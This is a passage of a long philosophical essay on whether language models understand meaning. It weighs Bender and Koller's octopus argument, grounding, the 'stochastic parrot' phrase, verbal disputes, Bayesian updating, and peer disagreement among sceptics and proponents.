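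No test result bears on this argument, because Nissani needs only the possibility of the second community. But people can be in a similar position. Mandelkern and Linzen retell the philosopher Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers, also called "water", has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, nothing in the speakers' beliefs distinguished the two liquids, yet each community's word referred to its own liquid. On this view, a model's words refer to whatever they refer to in the community whose text the developers used, even if the model can't tell which community that is. A sceptic who rejects this answer has to explain why the same ambiguity didn't prevent people from talking about water.

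Lupyan et al. (2026), writing from psychology in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, regard vocabularies as the product of many generations' work in finding useful ways to divide up the world. Hardly anyone could invent number words alone, but people learn them easily once they exist, and those who lack them struggle to keep track of exact quantities. On their account, a powerful enough system that has to predict text therefore learns both patterns among words and a compressed model of the world as people see it, including what causes what.

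Lupyan et al. write about intelligence rather than meaning, so a proponent who uses their work against the octopus argument has to add the premise that understanding language amounts to having such a model of the world. They predict that AI systems trained without any language would struggle with the more distinctively human abilities, such as reasoning by analogy and working out what others are thinking. They cite evidence that children who are born deaf and grow up without a conventional sign language have difficulty with tests of the second ability. Some neuroscientists disagree that language matters so much to thought, because the brain's language areas are not active during many nonverbal tasks. If a system trained only on video reasoned by analogy and worked out others' thoughts as well as today's chatbots do, Lupyan et al. would have to concede that language was less special than they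 thought. The result would not affect Bender and Koller's argument, because text could be the best training data for analogies without conveying anyone's communicative intent.

Van Duijn and colleagues describe another reply, from the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick, who thinks researchers should study models' internal representations instead of relying on thought experiments alone. This is good advice for researchers who agree on what to look for, but some do not. Piantadosi and Hill would look for relations among concepts, whereas Mandelkern and Linzen would not expect to find reference inside the model, because they think reference depends on history.

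### Whether the octopus still resembles a chatbot

Bender and Koller applied their argument to "any system trained only on the task of string prediction", which does not describe the chatbots people use today. The difference matters because, as they write in the same paper, a system trained on other data as well as text could conceivably learn meaning, to the extent that the added data reflect what speakers intend.

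One of Bender and Koller's examples is a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a code-sharing website, without ever seeing a program run. They argue that such a model could not learn to execute a program, because its data would not show what any program does. Colleagues objected that public code includes unit tests, which state what output a program should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner equipped to interpret these tests would have partial grounding, meaning some connection between the code and what it is about. An agent that runs its own code and receives the result has much more grounding. Bender and Koller also name photographs with captions and conversations marked for success as sources of grounding. Developers now train chatbots on something close to the latter, people's ratings of the chatbots' answers.

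So by Bender and Koller's own account, the argument doesn't show that current chatbots can't understand, though it doesn't follow that they do. A sceptic can say that the extra data are thin, and Lupyan et al. confirm that most training is still text prediction. But that objection falls far short of proving that learning meaning is impossible, because how much a system has learned from the extra data is a question of degree, which experiments can help to answer.

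Even Bender and Koller's case against purely unlabelled data looks weaker than it did. They imagined a model that had seen English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and thought it unreasonable to expect the model to say which part of a picture showed something cute. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that networks trained separately on text and on images organise their contents so similarly that a simple linear transformation can closely align them. Finding that transformation usually takes some matched pairs of words and pictures, but Piantadosi and Hill cite an experiment in which a few pairs were enough. If these findings hold, text contains a good deal of information about how the visible world is organised, and very little labelling might supply most of what the model lacked. Whether this counts as "implicit grounding",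 the term used in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, again depends on the definition.

The same changes have led some writers to narrow their use of Bender's best-known phrase for language models. In a 2021 paper, Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (a different researcher from Melanie Mitchell) called a language model a "stochastic parrot" because it stitches together sequences of words according to probability, "without any reference to meaning". According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, which quotes at length from Margaret Mitchell's March 2026 post "No, 'AI' is not a Stochastic Parrot", Mitchell distinguishes language models from the AI systems built with them and says that the systems aren't stochastic parrots. Mitchell still defends the phrase for the models, because a model "is rewarded for correctly predicting the next piece" of text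 in training and later reproduces small spans of text that are likely to follow what came before. This restricts the phrase to roughly the target that Bender and Koller had in 2020. In Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks*, a writer who is sympathetic to the metaphor reports "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" when describing agents, and prefers "stochastic flocks".

Bender, in *Artificial Intelligence* (January 2026), objects to a different boundary. Bender classes language models with image and video generators as "synthetic media generating machines" and sets them apart from programs for translation, transcription or protein folding. In this view, these are separate, purpose-built systems, and calling them all AI creates the illusion of one thing that can learn flexibly. The point holds for protein folding but is harder to apply to translation and transcription, since one chatbot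 can now do both and describe photographs as well. Bender's advice about definitions is easier to accept. Bender warns that discussions of artificial intelligence without a working definition "risk incoherence", and that attempts to define it by comparison with people tend to fail because human intelligence is itself ill-defined.

Slogans carry the same risk. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* finds at least seven claims that people make by calling models stochastic parrots. One is that a model only records which words tend to follow which, and the essay treats this as refuted. (The reader who pointed out the arithmetic example objects that the 2021 paper never made this claim.) Another is that models' abilities will collapse in unfamiliar conditions. This can be tested, and the essay argues that it looks weaker as models improve. A third is that reasoning means giving reasons to others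 and answering for them, so a machine that nobody can hold to account does not reason, however good its answers are. No progress in engineering could refute that. People who share the slogan may therefore disagree about what would change their minds, and someone who loses the argument about one claim can move to another without noticing.

### Taking the word away

Chalmers's procedure of banning the disputed word can show how much of this dispute is verbal. Two people arguing about whether Pluto is a planet would probably stop if they agreed on what "planet" means, but people arguing about whether Oswald killed Kennedy would not, because they already agree on what "killed" means. If people still disagree without using the word "understand", their dispute is not only verbal, provided that the remaining disagreement was part of the original argument. The ban also covers synonyms, so a sceptic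 can't replace "understand" with "truly grasp".

The test leaves little to disagree about in the case of the octopus. The octopus predicts B's replies well in ordinary conversation and has learned that "coconut" appears in the same places as "mango", but it can't pick out a coconut from a row of objects. Bender and Koller could accept all of this, and so could Piantadosi and Hill. Mandelkern and Linzen would add that the word has a history leading back to real coconuts, which the others have no obvious reason to deny. They differ over which of these facts they call "meaning". *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) similarly concluded that language data are obviously enough if understanding is structural knowledge, and obviously not enough if it is the ability to act in the world. The only other disagreement left would be over predictions of how long the octopus could keep up the deception.

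But Bender and Koller could stipulate what the octopus can do because they made it up. The parties may have more left to disagree about when it comes to real models, whose behavior nobody can stipulate. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) lists four things that philosophers who study knowledge have taken understanding to be. Each gives the two sides a different way to restate their disagreement without the word "understand". The paper's example of a doctor who has received a diagnosis from an AI model can illustrate all four.

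Philosophers such as James Woodward and Michael Strevens hold that understanding something means grasping what it depends on and what would happen if one changed it. Without the word "understanding" (or "grasping"), the doctor's question is whether the model's answers would change as the disease would if someone intervened, for example by stopping a drug. The sides disagree about this factual question. Some sceptics hold that a system can't learn about causes from static data and needs to experiment in the world. Lupyan et al. cite evidence that models have learned causal links from text that researchers thought nobody could learn by passive observation. Models' answers to questions about unfamiliar interventions, which researchers can check, would provide evidence for one side or the other.

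Alison Hills and Henk de Regt connect understanding with ability. The doctor would ask whether the model still gets the diagnosis right when someone rewords the case in ways that shouldn't matter, and whether it also succeeds on cases unlike those it was trained on. The sides disagree about this fact too. Sceptics point to errors like the one about the "ukulele" pun, and *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* points to research mathematics, where models now reason at the level of human experts. There is also a disagreement about value, because somebody has to decide how much robustness is enough. A model that still answers correctly after 95 out of 100 rewordings may be good enough to help with homework but not to prescribe drugs. Two people could agree on the 95 and still disagree about whether it is enough, because they differ over how bad the remaining errors would be.

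Others, including Catherine Elgin and Jonathan Kvanvig, think understanding is a matter of connections, such as whether a model's diagnosis fits with its description of the disease's course, complications and treatment. On this account, the two sides are closest on the facts. Bender and Koller allow that the octopus could produce internally coherent text, and Piantadosi and Hill think that relations of this kind make up most of meaning. They would disagree about how much coherence matters, since a good fantasy novel is coherent too. Part of that disagreement is factual, because researchers can measure whether models that give more coherent answers also give more accurate ones. If the two sides agreed on that and still disagreed about understanding, the remaining dispute would be about the word.

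Finally, Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher regard understanding as unification, or reducing many cases to a few underlying rules. The doctor would ask whether the model has stored a great many descriptions of patients or found something general that accounts for them. Bender and Koller assumed that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies to keep going, whereas Lupyan et al. think the pressure to predict leads a model to the structure behind the text. This is a factual disagreement that researchers can investigate by looking inside models. A second factual question is whether the rules describe diseases or only the way people write about them. These would differ where medical writing is wrong, so a test could use illnesses that textbooks described incorrectly until recently and ask the model to work from the patients' data.

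The dispute is therefore partly factual, at least for real models. Under each of the four accounts, some proponents and some sceptics would disagree on at least one factual question. They may also find that they didn't need to argue about all four accounts at once, since the same person could be a sceptic about causes and a proponent about coherence.

However, none of the four accounts mentions communicative intent or contact with the world, so a model might satisfy all of them and still not understand in Bender and Koller's sense. Nor would satisfying them persuade a sceptic who thinks that speakers must be answerable for what they say. That sceptic and a proponent disagree about whether society should treat a machine as a party to a conversation, with commitments it can be held to. This is a question of value, which is easier to see without the word "understand".

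### Arguing about how to use the word

Cohnitz (2020) writes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that when a dispute really is merely verbal, it should be declared over. But people who disagree only about a word sometimes have good reason to continue. Suppose the law forbids torture, and two officials agree on every detail of what an interrogator did to a prisoner but not on whether it was torture. Without the word, they would have no facts left to argue about, but a great deal depends on which of them gets their way. They are arguing about how people ought to use the word, which philosophers call metalinguistic negotiation. It often looks like an argument about the facts, because each official asserts that the treatment was or was not torture. Chalmers accepts that, although often nothing important depends on a word, there is sometimes "a serious practical question about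 what we ought to count" under it.

"Understand" is plausibly a word of this kind, because people rely more on someone they think understands a subject. Queloz and Beckmann want to keep using the word for AI models and keep its connection to trust, but drop the assumption that having one ability implies having the others. For example, people usually expect someone who can explain how to do something to be able to do it. They argue that this inference is unsafe for models, because different and sometimes competing mechanisms may produce the explanation and the performance.

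Margaret Mitchell starts from much the same observation. In the March post, she writes that words such as "thought" and "understanding" were "all developed to describe other kinds of things". But she worries about "anthropomorphic traps", in which fluent language leads people to assume a humanlike mechanism behind it, and offers the parrot as a way to resist them. In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities*, Bender likewise describes the phrase as a way "to make vivid" the idea that these systems do not understand.

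Mitchell, Queloz and Beckmann agree that the ordinary word "understand" brings expectations that models don't meet. One side would discourage people from using the word, and the other would redefine it. Findings about people would help settle this, which findings about models alone can't do. Researchers could tell half of a group of doctors that a program "understands" medicine and the other half that it "predicts medical text", then count how many of its mistakes each half catches. If the first half missed many more, that would be a reason to avoid the word, or at least to add a warning. If the second half ignored good advice from the program, that would be a reason to keep the word.

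People can also negotiate over what a word should mean without knowing it. In the same comment under *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, the reader who pointed out the arithmetic example distinguishes a descriptive claim, that only speakers in a shared social world can use language well, from a prescriptive one, that nothing outside such a world should count as using language. The commenter thinks models have provided evidence against the descriptive claim and that sceptics have been moving to the prescriptive one. This is hard to verify without following particular sceptics over time. Proponents can also shift their definition, by treating whatever the newest model can do as what understanding always was.

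Tim Crane makes a related point about intelligence in his conversation with Arnold. He regards "intelligent" as an evaluative word, like "rational" or "moral", which people use to assess how well someone thinks or acts. On this view, intelligence has no hidden nature for scientists to discover, although they can still learn plenty about what people and machines can do. If "understand" were purely evaluative too, experts could agree on all the facts about a model and still assess it differently. But "understand" is not purely evaluative. Saying that a mechanic understands engines is partly praise, but it also implies something definite that could be false, for example that the mechanic could find an unfamiliar fault.

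### Whether anyone can do without the concept

Some sceptics would rather drop the concept of understanding than negotiate its meaning, and would describe models only in mathematical and statistical terms. Queloz and Beckmann call these sceptics deflationists. In what they call the reintroduction argument, they argue that the deflationist position is unstable because anyone who has to decide when to trust a model will bring the concept back under another name.

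In this argument, a doctor has to decide whether a language model's diagnosis is worth following. A mathematical description of the network doesn't help, because it is accurate whether or not the diagnosis is worth following. The same is true of the statement that the model matches patterns. The doctor needs to know whether those patterns follow how causes, symptoms and treatments depend on each other, rather than which words tend to occur together. But that distinction serves the same purpose as the one between understanding and parroting. A deflationist who uses it to decide what to trust is still using the concept of understanding, even if they avoid the word.

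Queloz and Beckmann give three reasons why a doctor can't rely on reliability statistics alone and ignore how a model reaches its diagnoses, even if it gets 95 per cent of them right. First, the model may be using shortcuts that will fail outside the test. Second, the doctor needs the model's record on cases similar to this patient's, but which cases are similar depends on what is wrong with the patient, and the doctor is still trying to find that out. Third, past successes justify trust in a new case only if something in the model persists from one case to the next, so the doctor has to ask what that is. This leads to the questions behind the four accounts: whether the model follows causes, whether its success survives changes, whether its answers fit together, and whether it has found a rule.

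The first answer is sound, but it counts against poor statistics more than against statistics as such. Testers can reword the cases, remove suspected shortcuts and include diseases that were rare in the training data. They can check whether the model is right about 70 per cent of the time when it reports 70 per cent confidence. Queloz and Beckmann would say that anyone who runs such tests is already asking about robust ability. That may be so, but the deflationist then concedes very little, because the tests still produce only error rates.

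Their second answer depends on imagining an unusual patient, with few similar cases to go by. In routine medicine there may be thousands, and doctors already prescribe some drugs because trials show that they work, without knowing how. Looking inside the model doesn't remove the need to decide which cases are alike, because a researcher who has traced how it reached one diagnosis must still judge whether it will work the same way for the next patient. Queloz and Beckmann accept that examining how a model produced a single answer supports only local trust, and that attributions of understanding in general give a reason for trust that later evidence can overturn. Knowing the mechanism can still add to the model's track record, since it may reveal a shortcut that no test has yet exposed.

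Distinguishing trustworthy from untrustworthy machines by how they work also doesn't bring back everything the word "understand" usually implies. Suppose one pocket calculator has a table of stored sums and another has a circuit that can add any two numbers that fit on the display. An engineer who knows this will trust the second with sums nobody has tried, because its workings follow the rules of addition. The engineer has looked past the calculator's record to how it works, as the doctor is supposed to do, but few people would say that the second calculator understands addition.

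Queloz and Beckmann could answer that the calculator does understand addition, in the limited sense they propose. Most sceptics can agree with that, since Bender and Koller never denied that machines can follow the rules of arithmetic when built to. Queloz and Beckmann could instead answer that a model's grasp of medicine involves far more connections than a circuit for adding, but then they need to say how many connections are enough, and of what kind.

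The argument works best against people who think the question is pointless, because it shows that a doctor who ignores differences in how models reach their answers may miss something that matters to the patient. It does not force a sceptic to say that models understand. Bender, for instance, could help the doctor choose between two models, recommend the one whose answers are based on the causes of the disease, and still maintain that neither understands language.

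## How shared evidence can leave people apart

Suppose a sceptic and a proponent agree to use "understand" for one ability, such as grasping what a situation depends on and what would happen if someone changed it. The sceptic thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain model has this ability, and the proponent thinks there is a 70 per cent chance. Both then read the same test results. Probability theory lets them work out how far apart they should be afterwards, based on what each thinks the results show.

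### Updating by Bayes' rule

The calculation is easiest with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The sceptic's 10 per cent is odds of 1/9, and the proponent's 70 per cent is odds of 7/3. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, write Bayes' rule in this form:

new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds

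The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is if the model understands than if it doesn't. A ratio above 1 raises a person's belief that the model understands, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

If a model that understands would pass a certain test 80 per cent of the time, and one that doesn't would pass 20 per cent of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that a model understands by 4. The sceptic's odds rise from 1/9 to 4/9, or from 10 to 31 per cent, and the proponent's rise from 7/3 to 28/3, or from 70 to 90 per cent. Five independent passes multiply the odds by 1,024, bringing the sceptic to about 99.1 per cent and the proponent to about 99.96 per cent.

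The gap shrinks from 60 percentage points to less than one, much as it did in the example of the joke. Only extreme priors or weak evidence could prevent this. The priors would have to be very extreme, since even someone who began at one in a million would reach roughly even odds after ten such passes. Weak evidence is a more plausible reason for the gap to persist. If each result had a ratio of only 1.1, five of them would take the sceptic from 10 to 15 per cent, and it would take 72 to reach 99 per cent.

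Researchers have seen far more than five results and still disagree. Either they don't reason like this, or some assumption in the example is false for them.

### Why five passes may not be enough

The results may not be independent. Independence here means that someone who already knew whether the model understands could learn nothing about one result from the others. Results from tests with similar questions usually aren't independent, because a model that has found a shortcut for one test has probably found it for the rest. In the extreme case, any model that passes the first test is certain to pass the other four. Five passes are then no more evidence than one, which leaves the sceptic at 31 per cent and the proponent at 90.

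The sceptic may instead reject the ratio of 4, perhaps because they think a large enough model without understanding would learn enough shortcuts to pass 80 per cent of the time too. The ratio is then 80/80, or 1, and the sceptic stays at 10 per cent after any number of passes. The proponent, who still uses a ratio of 4, rises to 99.96 per cent. Both have read the same papers and done the arithmetic correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 60 points to 90.

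A sceptic who dismisses every pass on a test because both kinds of model would pass equally often can't cite a failure on the same test as evidence against understanding. If both pass 80 per cent of the time, both fail 20 per cent of the time, so a failure also has a ratio of 1. The sceptic can, however, consistently give failures more weight than passes. Suppose a model with understanding would pass 95 per cent of the time and a model that relies on shortcuts 80 per cent. A pass then has a ratio of about 1.2, while a failure has a ratio of 5/20, or 1/4. Five passes would raise the sceptic's confidence that the model understands from 10 to 21 per cent, and one failure would then lower it to 6. A sceptic who gives little weight to 80 correct answers about puns but treats the "ukulele" mistake as decisive may be reasoning like this.

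Finally, a sceptic may hold that machine understanding is impossible in principle, which amounts to the prior of zero that no evidence can raise. But few people should be certain of a philosophical argument. Someone who is 95 per cent confident that such an argument works, and would give even odds if it failed, starts with a prior of 2.5 per cent. If they accepted the ratio of 4, five passes would take them to 96 per cent. To remain sceptical, they would also have to doubt that the tests measure what they are supposed to.

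### What a test takes for granted

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that experimenters never test a hypothesis alone. To derive a prediction from it, they need auxiliary assumptions, for example about how their instruments work. If the prediction fails, they learn that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point from physics to all knowledge, and philosophers now call it the Duhem-Quine thesis.

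The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two examples of how a failed prediction can leave open which assumption is wrong. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and questioned their assumption that there were only seven planets. Their calculations led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also disagreed with the theory, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, which does not exist. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's later replaced it.

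Tests of language models raise the same difficulty. Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that models could match or beat the average person on analogies between strings of letters, such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then gave models the same kind of problem with a shuffled alphabet. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version also requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which models did badly unless they could run a computer program. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) uses this exchange to show how a model might fail a test for some reason other than lacking the ability being tested. People have to count too, but they can look back at the shuffled alphabet, so counting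 may hardly slow them down.

Comparisons between people and models can also mislead when experimenters treat the two differently. In one study that Millière and Rathkopf describe, people did better than models at matching subjects with verbs in sentences with nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better.

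Successes need as much scrutiny as failures. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that a high score doesn't establish an ability unless the testers have ruled out shallow rules of thumb. A failure can also mislead. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she misunderstood the question. Psychologists routinely consider both possibilities. Millière and Rathkopf say that researchers who study language models tend to question successes but take failures at face value. They suspect that this comes from a reasonable wish not to see human abilities where there are none.

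The philosopher Larry Laudan argued that being able to save a belief by changing some other belief doesn't make it reasonable to do so, and this applies even if each side can always find a way to explain away a result. People can often check the other belief separately, as astronomers did when they pointed a telescope at the place where Neptune should be. If models did badly on the shuffled alphabet because they had trouble counting, models that can run a program should do much better on it, and if they don't, that explanation fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Quine would not have accepted this as a complete answer, because he thought the rules of good reasoning were themselves open to revision. But the two sides in the argument about analogies disagree about what the shuffled test requires of a model, and don't seem to disagree about anything as basic as those rules.

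### Moving apart on the same data

The same evidence can also push two reasonable people in opposite directions. Jern and colleagues imagine that Smith and Jones have left an unfinished chess game in a faculty lounge. Alice and Bob look at the board and agree that white is winning. Alice concludes that Smith is the stronger player because she thinks Smith is playing white, while Bob thinks Jones is playing white and concludes that Jones is stronger.

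Jern and colleagues prove when the same evidence can move two people's beliefs apart. If both people agree on how probable each result is under each hypothesis, and nothing else affects the result, their beliefs must move in the same direction, whatever their priors. Their beliefs may move apart if some further factor affects the result, such as who is playing white. This can happen even when they agree on how that factor works and differ only in how probable they think it is.

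Jern and colleagues apply this to a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Both groups became more convinced of what they already believed. Jern and colleagues suppose that Alice thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the death penalty deters crime, while Bob thinks the chance is 20 per cent, and that each believes most experts disagree with them. Both assume that studies usually find the truth when the experts' consensus is right, but are no better than a coin toss when it is wrong, because researchers' biases affect the results. Alice and Bob therefore each have a reason to discount the study they disagree with. With the probabilities that Jern and colleagues chose, reading both studies moves Alice from 80 to about 88 per cent and Bob from 20 to about 12.

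In a closer parallel to the debate about language models, a 1991 experiment had supporters and opponents of nuclear power read about a real breakdown that engineers had safely contained. The supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and the opponents became more certain that it wasn't. Jern and colleagues suggest that the supporters expected breakdowns in any system and judged safety by whether people could contain them, while the opponents took any breakdown as a sign of danger. Similarly, a language model might make a mistake in a proof and correct it when a user asks it to check its work. A proponent may think that only a system with some grasp of the proof could have found the mistake. A sceptic may think that a system that grasped the proof wouldn't have made the mistake, and that the user's question hinted that there was one.

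These explanations show only that the people in the old experiments could have been reasoning well. To test whether people do reason this way, Jern and colleagues gave 417 people recruited online a medical puzzle with four invented diseases in two classes. In one version, participants saw two conflicting test results, one pointing to a common disease and the other to a rare disease in the other class. Since the results couldn't both be right, a careful reasoner should discount the rare disease and become more confident about the class of the common one. When the experimenters also asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43 per cent of participants became more confident, compared with 22 per cent in a version where the results should have cancelled out. Without that question, the most common response was to become less confident. People's starting beliefs therefore changed their reactions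 in roughly the direction the theory predicts, but many individuals didn't respond as predicted.

The theory can excuse only some disagreements. *Rational Polarization* points out that, under standard Bayesian assumptions, a person's present opinion must match their estimate of their future rational opinion. A sceptic who expects next year's results to leave them more sceptical on balance should therefore be more sceptical already. Alice and Bob can move apart when they see the chessboard, but neither could have predicted which way they would move. Under the same assumptions, a researcher who can always tell in advance which camp the next paper will help is making a mistake. *Rational Polarization* goes on to reject these assumptions and argues that even predictable polarisation can be rational.

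### Whether knowing about the disagreement should end it

So far the sceptic and the proponent have learned only from experiments. They could also learn from each other's opinions, because an informed person's opinion is evidence.

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same priors, and their current probabilities for a claim are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two have seen quite different evidence. In his example, two people have a coin of unknown bias, and both start by considering every bias equally likely. Each tosses the coin once in private. The one who sees heads puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who sees tails puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

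Common knowledge means that both people know something, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on. Two people can know each other's probabilities without having common knowledge of them, as another of Aumann's examples shows (the names are added here). There are four equally likely situations, and a claim is true in situations 1 and 4. Ann finds out only whether the situation is one of the first two or one of the last two. Ben finds out only whether it is situation 4. If it is situation 1, Ann puts the claim at 1/2 and Ben puts it at 1/3, and each can work out the other's number. But for all Ben knows, it could be situation 3, in which case Ann wouldn't know whether he was at 1/3 or certain. If Ben announces his 1/3, he rules out situation 4 for both of them. If Ann had been told it was one of the last two, she would now know that it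 was situation 3 and the claim was false. She announces that she is still at 1/2, so Ben learns that it must be situation 1 or 2 and moves to 1/2 as well.

Equal priors are the requirement that most clearly fails in the dispute about language models. To have the same priors in Aumann's sense, two people must agree beforehand on how probable it is that models understand, and also on how probable every possible result would be if models understand and if they don't. The sceptic who thinks shortcuts would produce the same scores therefore has a different prior from the proponent's, even if both began by giving a 10 per cent probability that models understand. They also need to be discussing the same claim, which they aren't if they mean different things by "understand".

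Common knowledge is less of an obstacle, because prominent sceptics and proponents have stated their views publicly and answered each other for years, although few give probabilities. Aumann's theorem is also still relevant, although its other assumptions are strict. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a summary quoted by Econlib (2015), note that later researchers proved similar results under weaker assumptions.

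Aumann discusses John Harsanyi's view that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities, so a difference in their priors needs explaining. Aumann admits that people who respect each other "disagree heartily", which might count against this view, but he doesn't consider it conclusive. Each person may think the other is systematically biased, and so not accept the other's probability as a fair summary of the evidence.

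#### Disagreement between peers

Philosophers ask what a person should do after learning that an epistemic peer (someone equally well placed to judge the question) disagrees with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on disagreement describes four main answers.

The equal weight view holds that a peer's opinion counts as much as one's own. Suppose two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic divide a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 per person while the other gets $45. Each should give the two answers roughly equal probability, and neither should dismiss the other's answer just because it differs from their own. In the example above, this view would move both the sceptic and the proponent to about 40 per cent.

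On the steadfast view, people may keep their opinions. Some of its defenders say that a person may have an insight they can't put into words. A linguist with decades of experience of how children learn to talk could claim such an insight, but so could an engineer who has spent years training models, and the argument doesn't favour either of them. Other defenders argue that one body of evidence can justify more than one opinion, which would mean that Harsanyi was wrong.

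Jennifer Lackey argues for a justificationist view, on which how far a person should revise a belief when a colleague disagrees depends on how strong the person's reasons were beforehand. If a colleague suddenly denies that 2 + 2 = 4, it is more reasonable to wonder what is wrong with the colleague than to doubt the sum. This helps only someone whose case was already overwhelming, and experts on language models disagree about which side has such a case.

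Thomas Kelly's total evidence view holds that what people should believe after a disagreement depends on the original evidence as well as on their opinions about it. He imagines two people whose shared evidence supports a probability of 30 per cent, but who misjudge it and arrive at 70 and 90. Kelly finds it implausible that 80 would become the reasonable answer just because they averaged their estimates. If he is right, researchers can't work out what to believe by averaging the opinions in a survey of their field, because the whole field may have misjudged the experiments.

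All of this matters only if the parties are peers. King, in *Disagreement*, asks how often the people who disagree with us are our peers, and how often we have reason to think they are. Sceptics and proponents may well not see each other as peers. In the 2022 survey, opinions about understanding were correlated with opinions about scale and about the need for linguistic structure. A proponent who already thinks a sceptic is wrong about scale has some reason to expect them to be wrong about understanding too, and the sceptic has the same kind of reason to doubt the proponent. But the Stanford Encyclopedia's article suggests that people who have no good reason to think either party is better placed should probably respond as they would to a peer. Opinions about scale rest on much of the same disputed evidence as opinions about understanding, so they are a doubtful reason to deny that someone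 is a peer. A better reason would be that a critic had tried only models from several years ago, or that an engineer had never read any research on how people learn language.

### Where different starting beliefs could come from

A low prior can come from experience with earlier machines, such as Eliza, the chatbot that gave the Eliza effect its name. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described it in 1966. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by finding keywords in what the user typed and turning the sentence back into a question. Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who knew it was only a program, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

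Eliza is good evidence that people will feel understood by a program that understands nothing. As evidence of understanding, the feeling therefore has a likelihood ratio not far above 1, and a sceptic is right to give it little weight. But Eliza could not have solved an unfamiliar mathematics problem, so it provides little evidence about how often a system without understanding would solve one. Sceptics may also argue that earlier claims of machine understanding turned out to be wrong, so the next one probably will too. That argument is stronger the more similar the machines are, and a short list of handwritten rules has little in common with a network that has learned billions of parameters from text.

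Training in a discipline could have a similar effect, though the surveys can't show whether people's training, careers or opinions came first. Carchidi, in *What Language Models Don't Do For Us*, complains that language models have mostly given authors more material for views they already held. Carchidi adds that people picture these models very differently, and not necessarily because they have too little experience with them. These are one observer's impressions, but they fit the correlations between opinions in the 2022 survey.

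#### The quarrel in linguistics

*Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (Hao, 2025) gives a social explanation of a related dispute. Generative linguists, who follow Noam Chomsky, try to explain language by a system of rules, and they think children are born with part of that system. In 2023 Steven Piantadosi wrote that modern language models refute this approach. Hao argues that neither side can win because their frameworks are incommensurable, meaning so different that an argument made in one does not count in the other.

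Hao gives the example of Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". In 1957 Chomsky said that any statistical model would treat it as no closer to English than the same words in reverse order, since nobody had ever used either. Most language models give the original a higher probability, so that claim was false. But Hao reads Chomsky as making a different point, that a learner must be able to generalise beyond the sentences it has seen. Language models can do this, so on this reading the two sides agree.

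Researchers also use different standards for knowing a rule of grammar. Generative linguists ask whether a speaker judges a sentence to be well formed, while researchers who test models usually ask whether the model gives the well-formed sentence in a pair a higher probability. A model can pass the second test even if it doesn't rule out the ill-formed sentence, so the same model may count as knowing the rule by one standard but not the other.

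Hao then explains the fortunes of the two fields by their sources of support. Generative linguistics grew in the 1960s with the help of American defence money, much of it meant for machine translation. That funding stopped when the government began to require clear military relevance. Companies and a great many users support language-model research. OpenAI publicised its models' ability to write text in 2019, but Piantadosi declared victory only after ChatGPT's commercial success. Hao takes this timing as a sign that the success prompted the declaration.

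The history of funding is well documented and helps to explain why one field has grown faster than the other, but it is much weaker evidence about why any particular linguist believes what they do. Models improved a great deal between 2019 and 2023, so Piantadosi may have been responding to better evidence. Hao's examples also don't show that the two frameworks can't be compared. Hao explains both standards of grammatical knowledge to the same reader, and researchers could test a model by both. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on underdetermination argues more generally that even if evidence alone doesn't determine what scientists conclude, that doesn't show that social or political interests explain the rest.

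#### Careers and motives

Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, a group of academics and students at Boston University, think self-interest distorts opinion on both sides. Executives at AI companies gain if people believe their predictions. Writers, artists and professors may lose income or status to the technology, and the group argues that this leads them to accept weak arguments against it. They quote the psychologist Paul Bloom, who compared asking academics about ChatGPT to asking taxi drivers about Uber.

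They present no data on whether people in more threatened jobs are more sceptical, and most of their essay is about reliability, energy use and copyright rather than understanding. They concede that people's motives don't refute their arguments, and that people whose work the technology affects may know things that others don't. Carchidi admits that "cynicism is not an argument" but goes further, suspecting that some participants keep the debate going to maintain a public persona.

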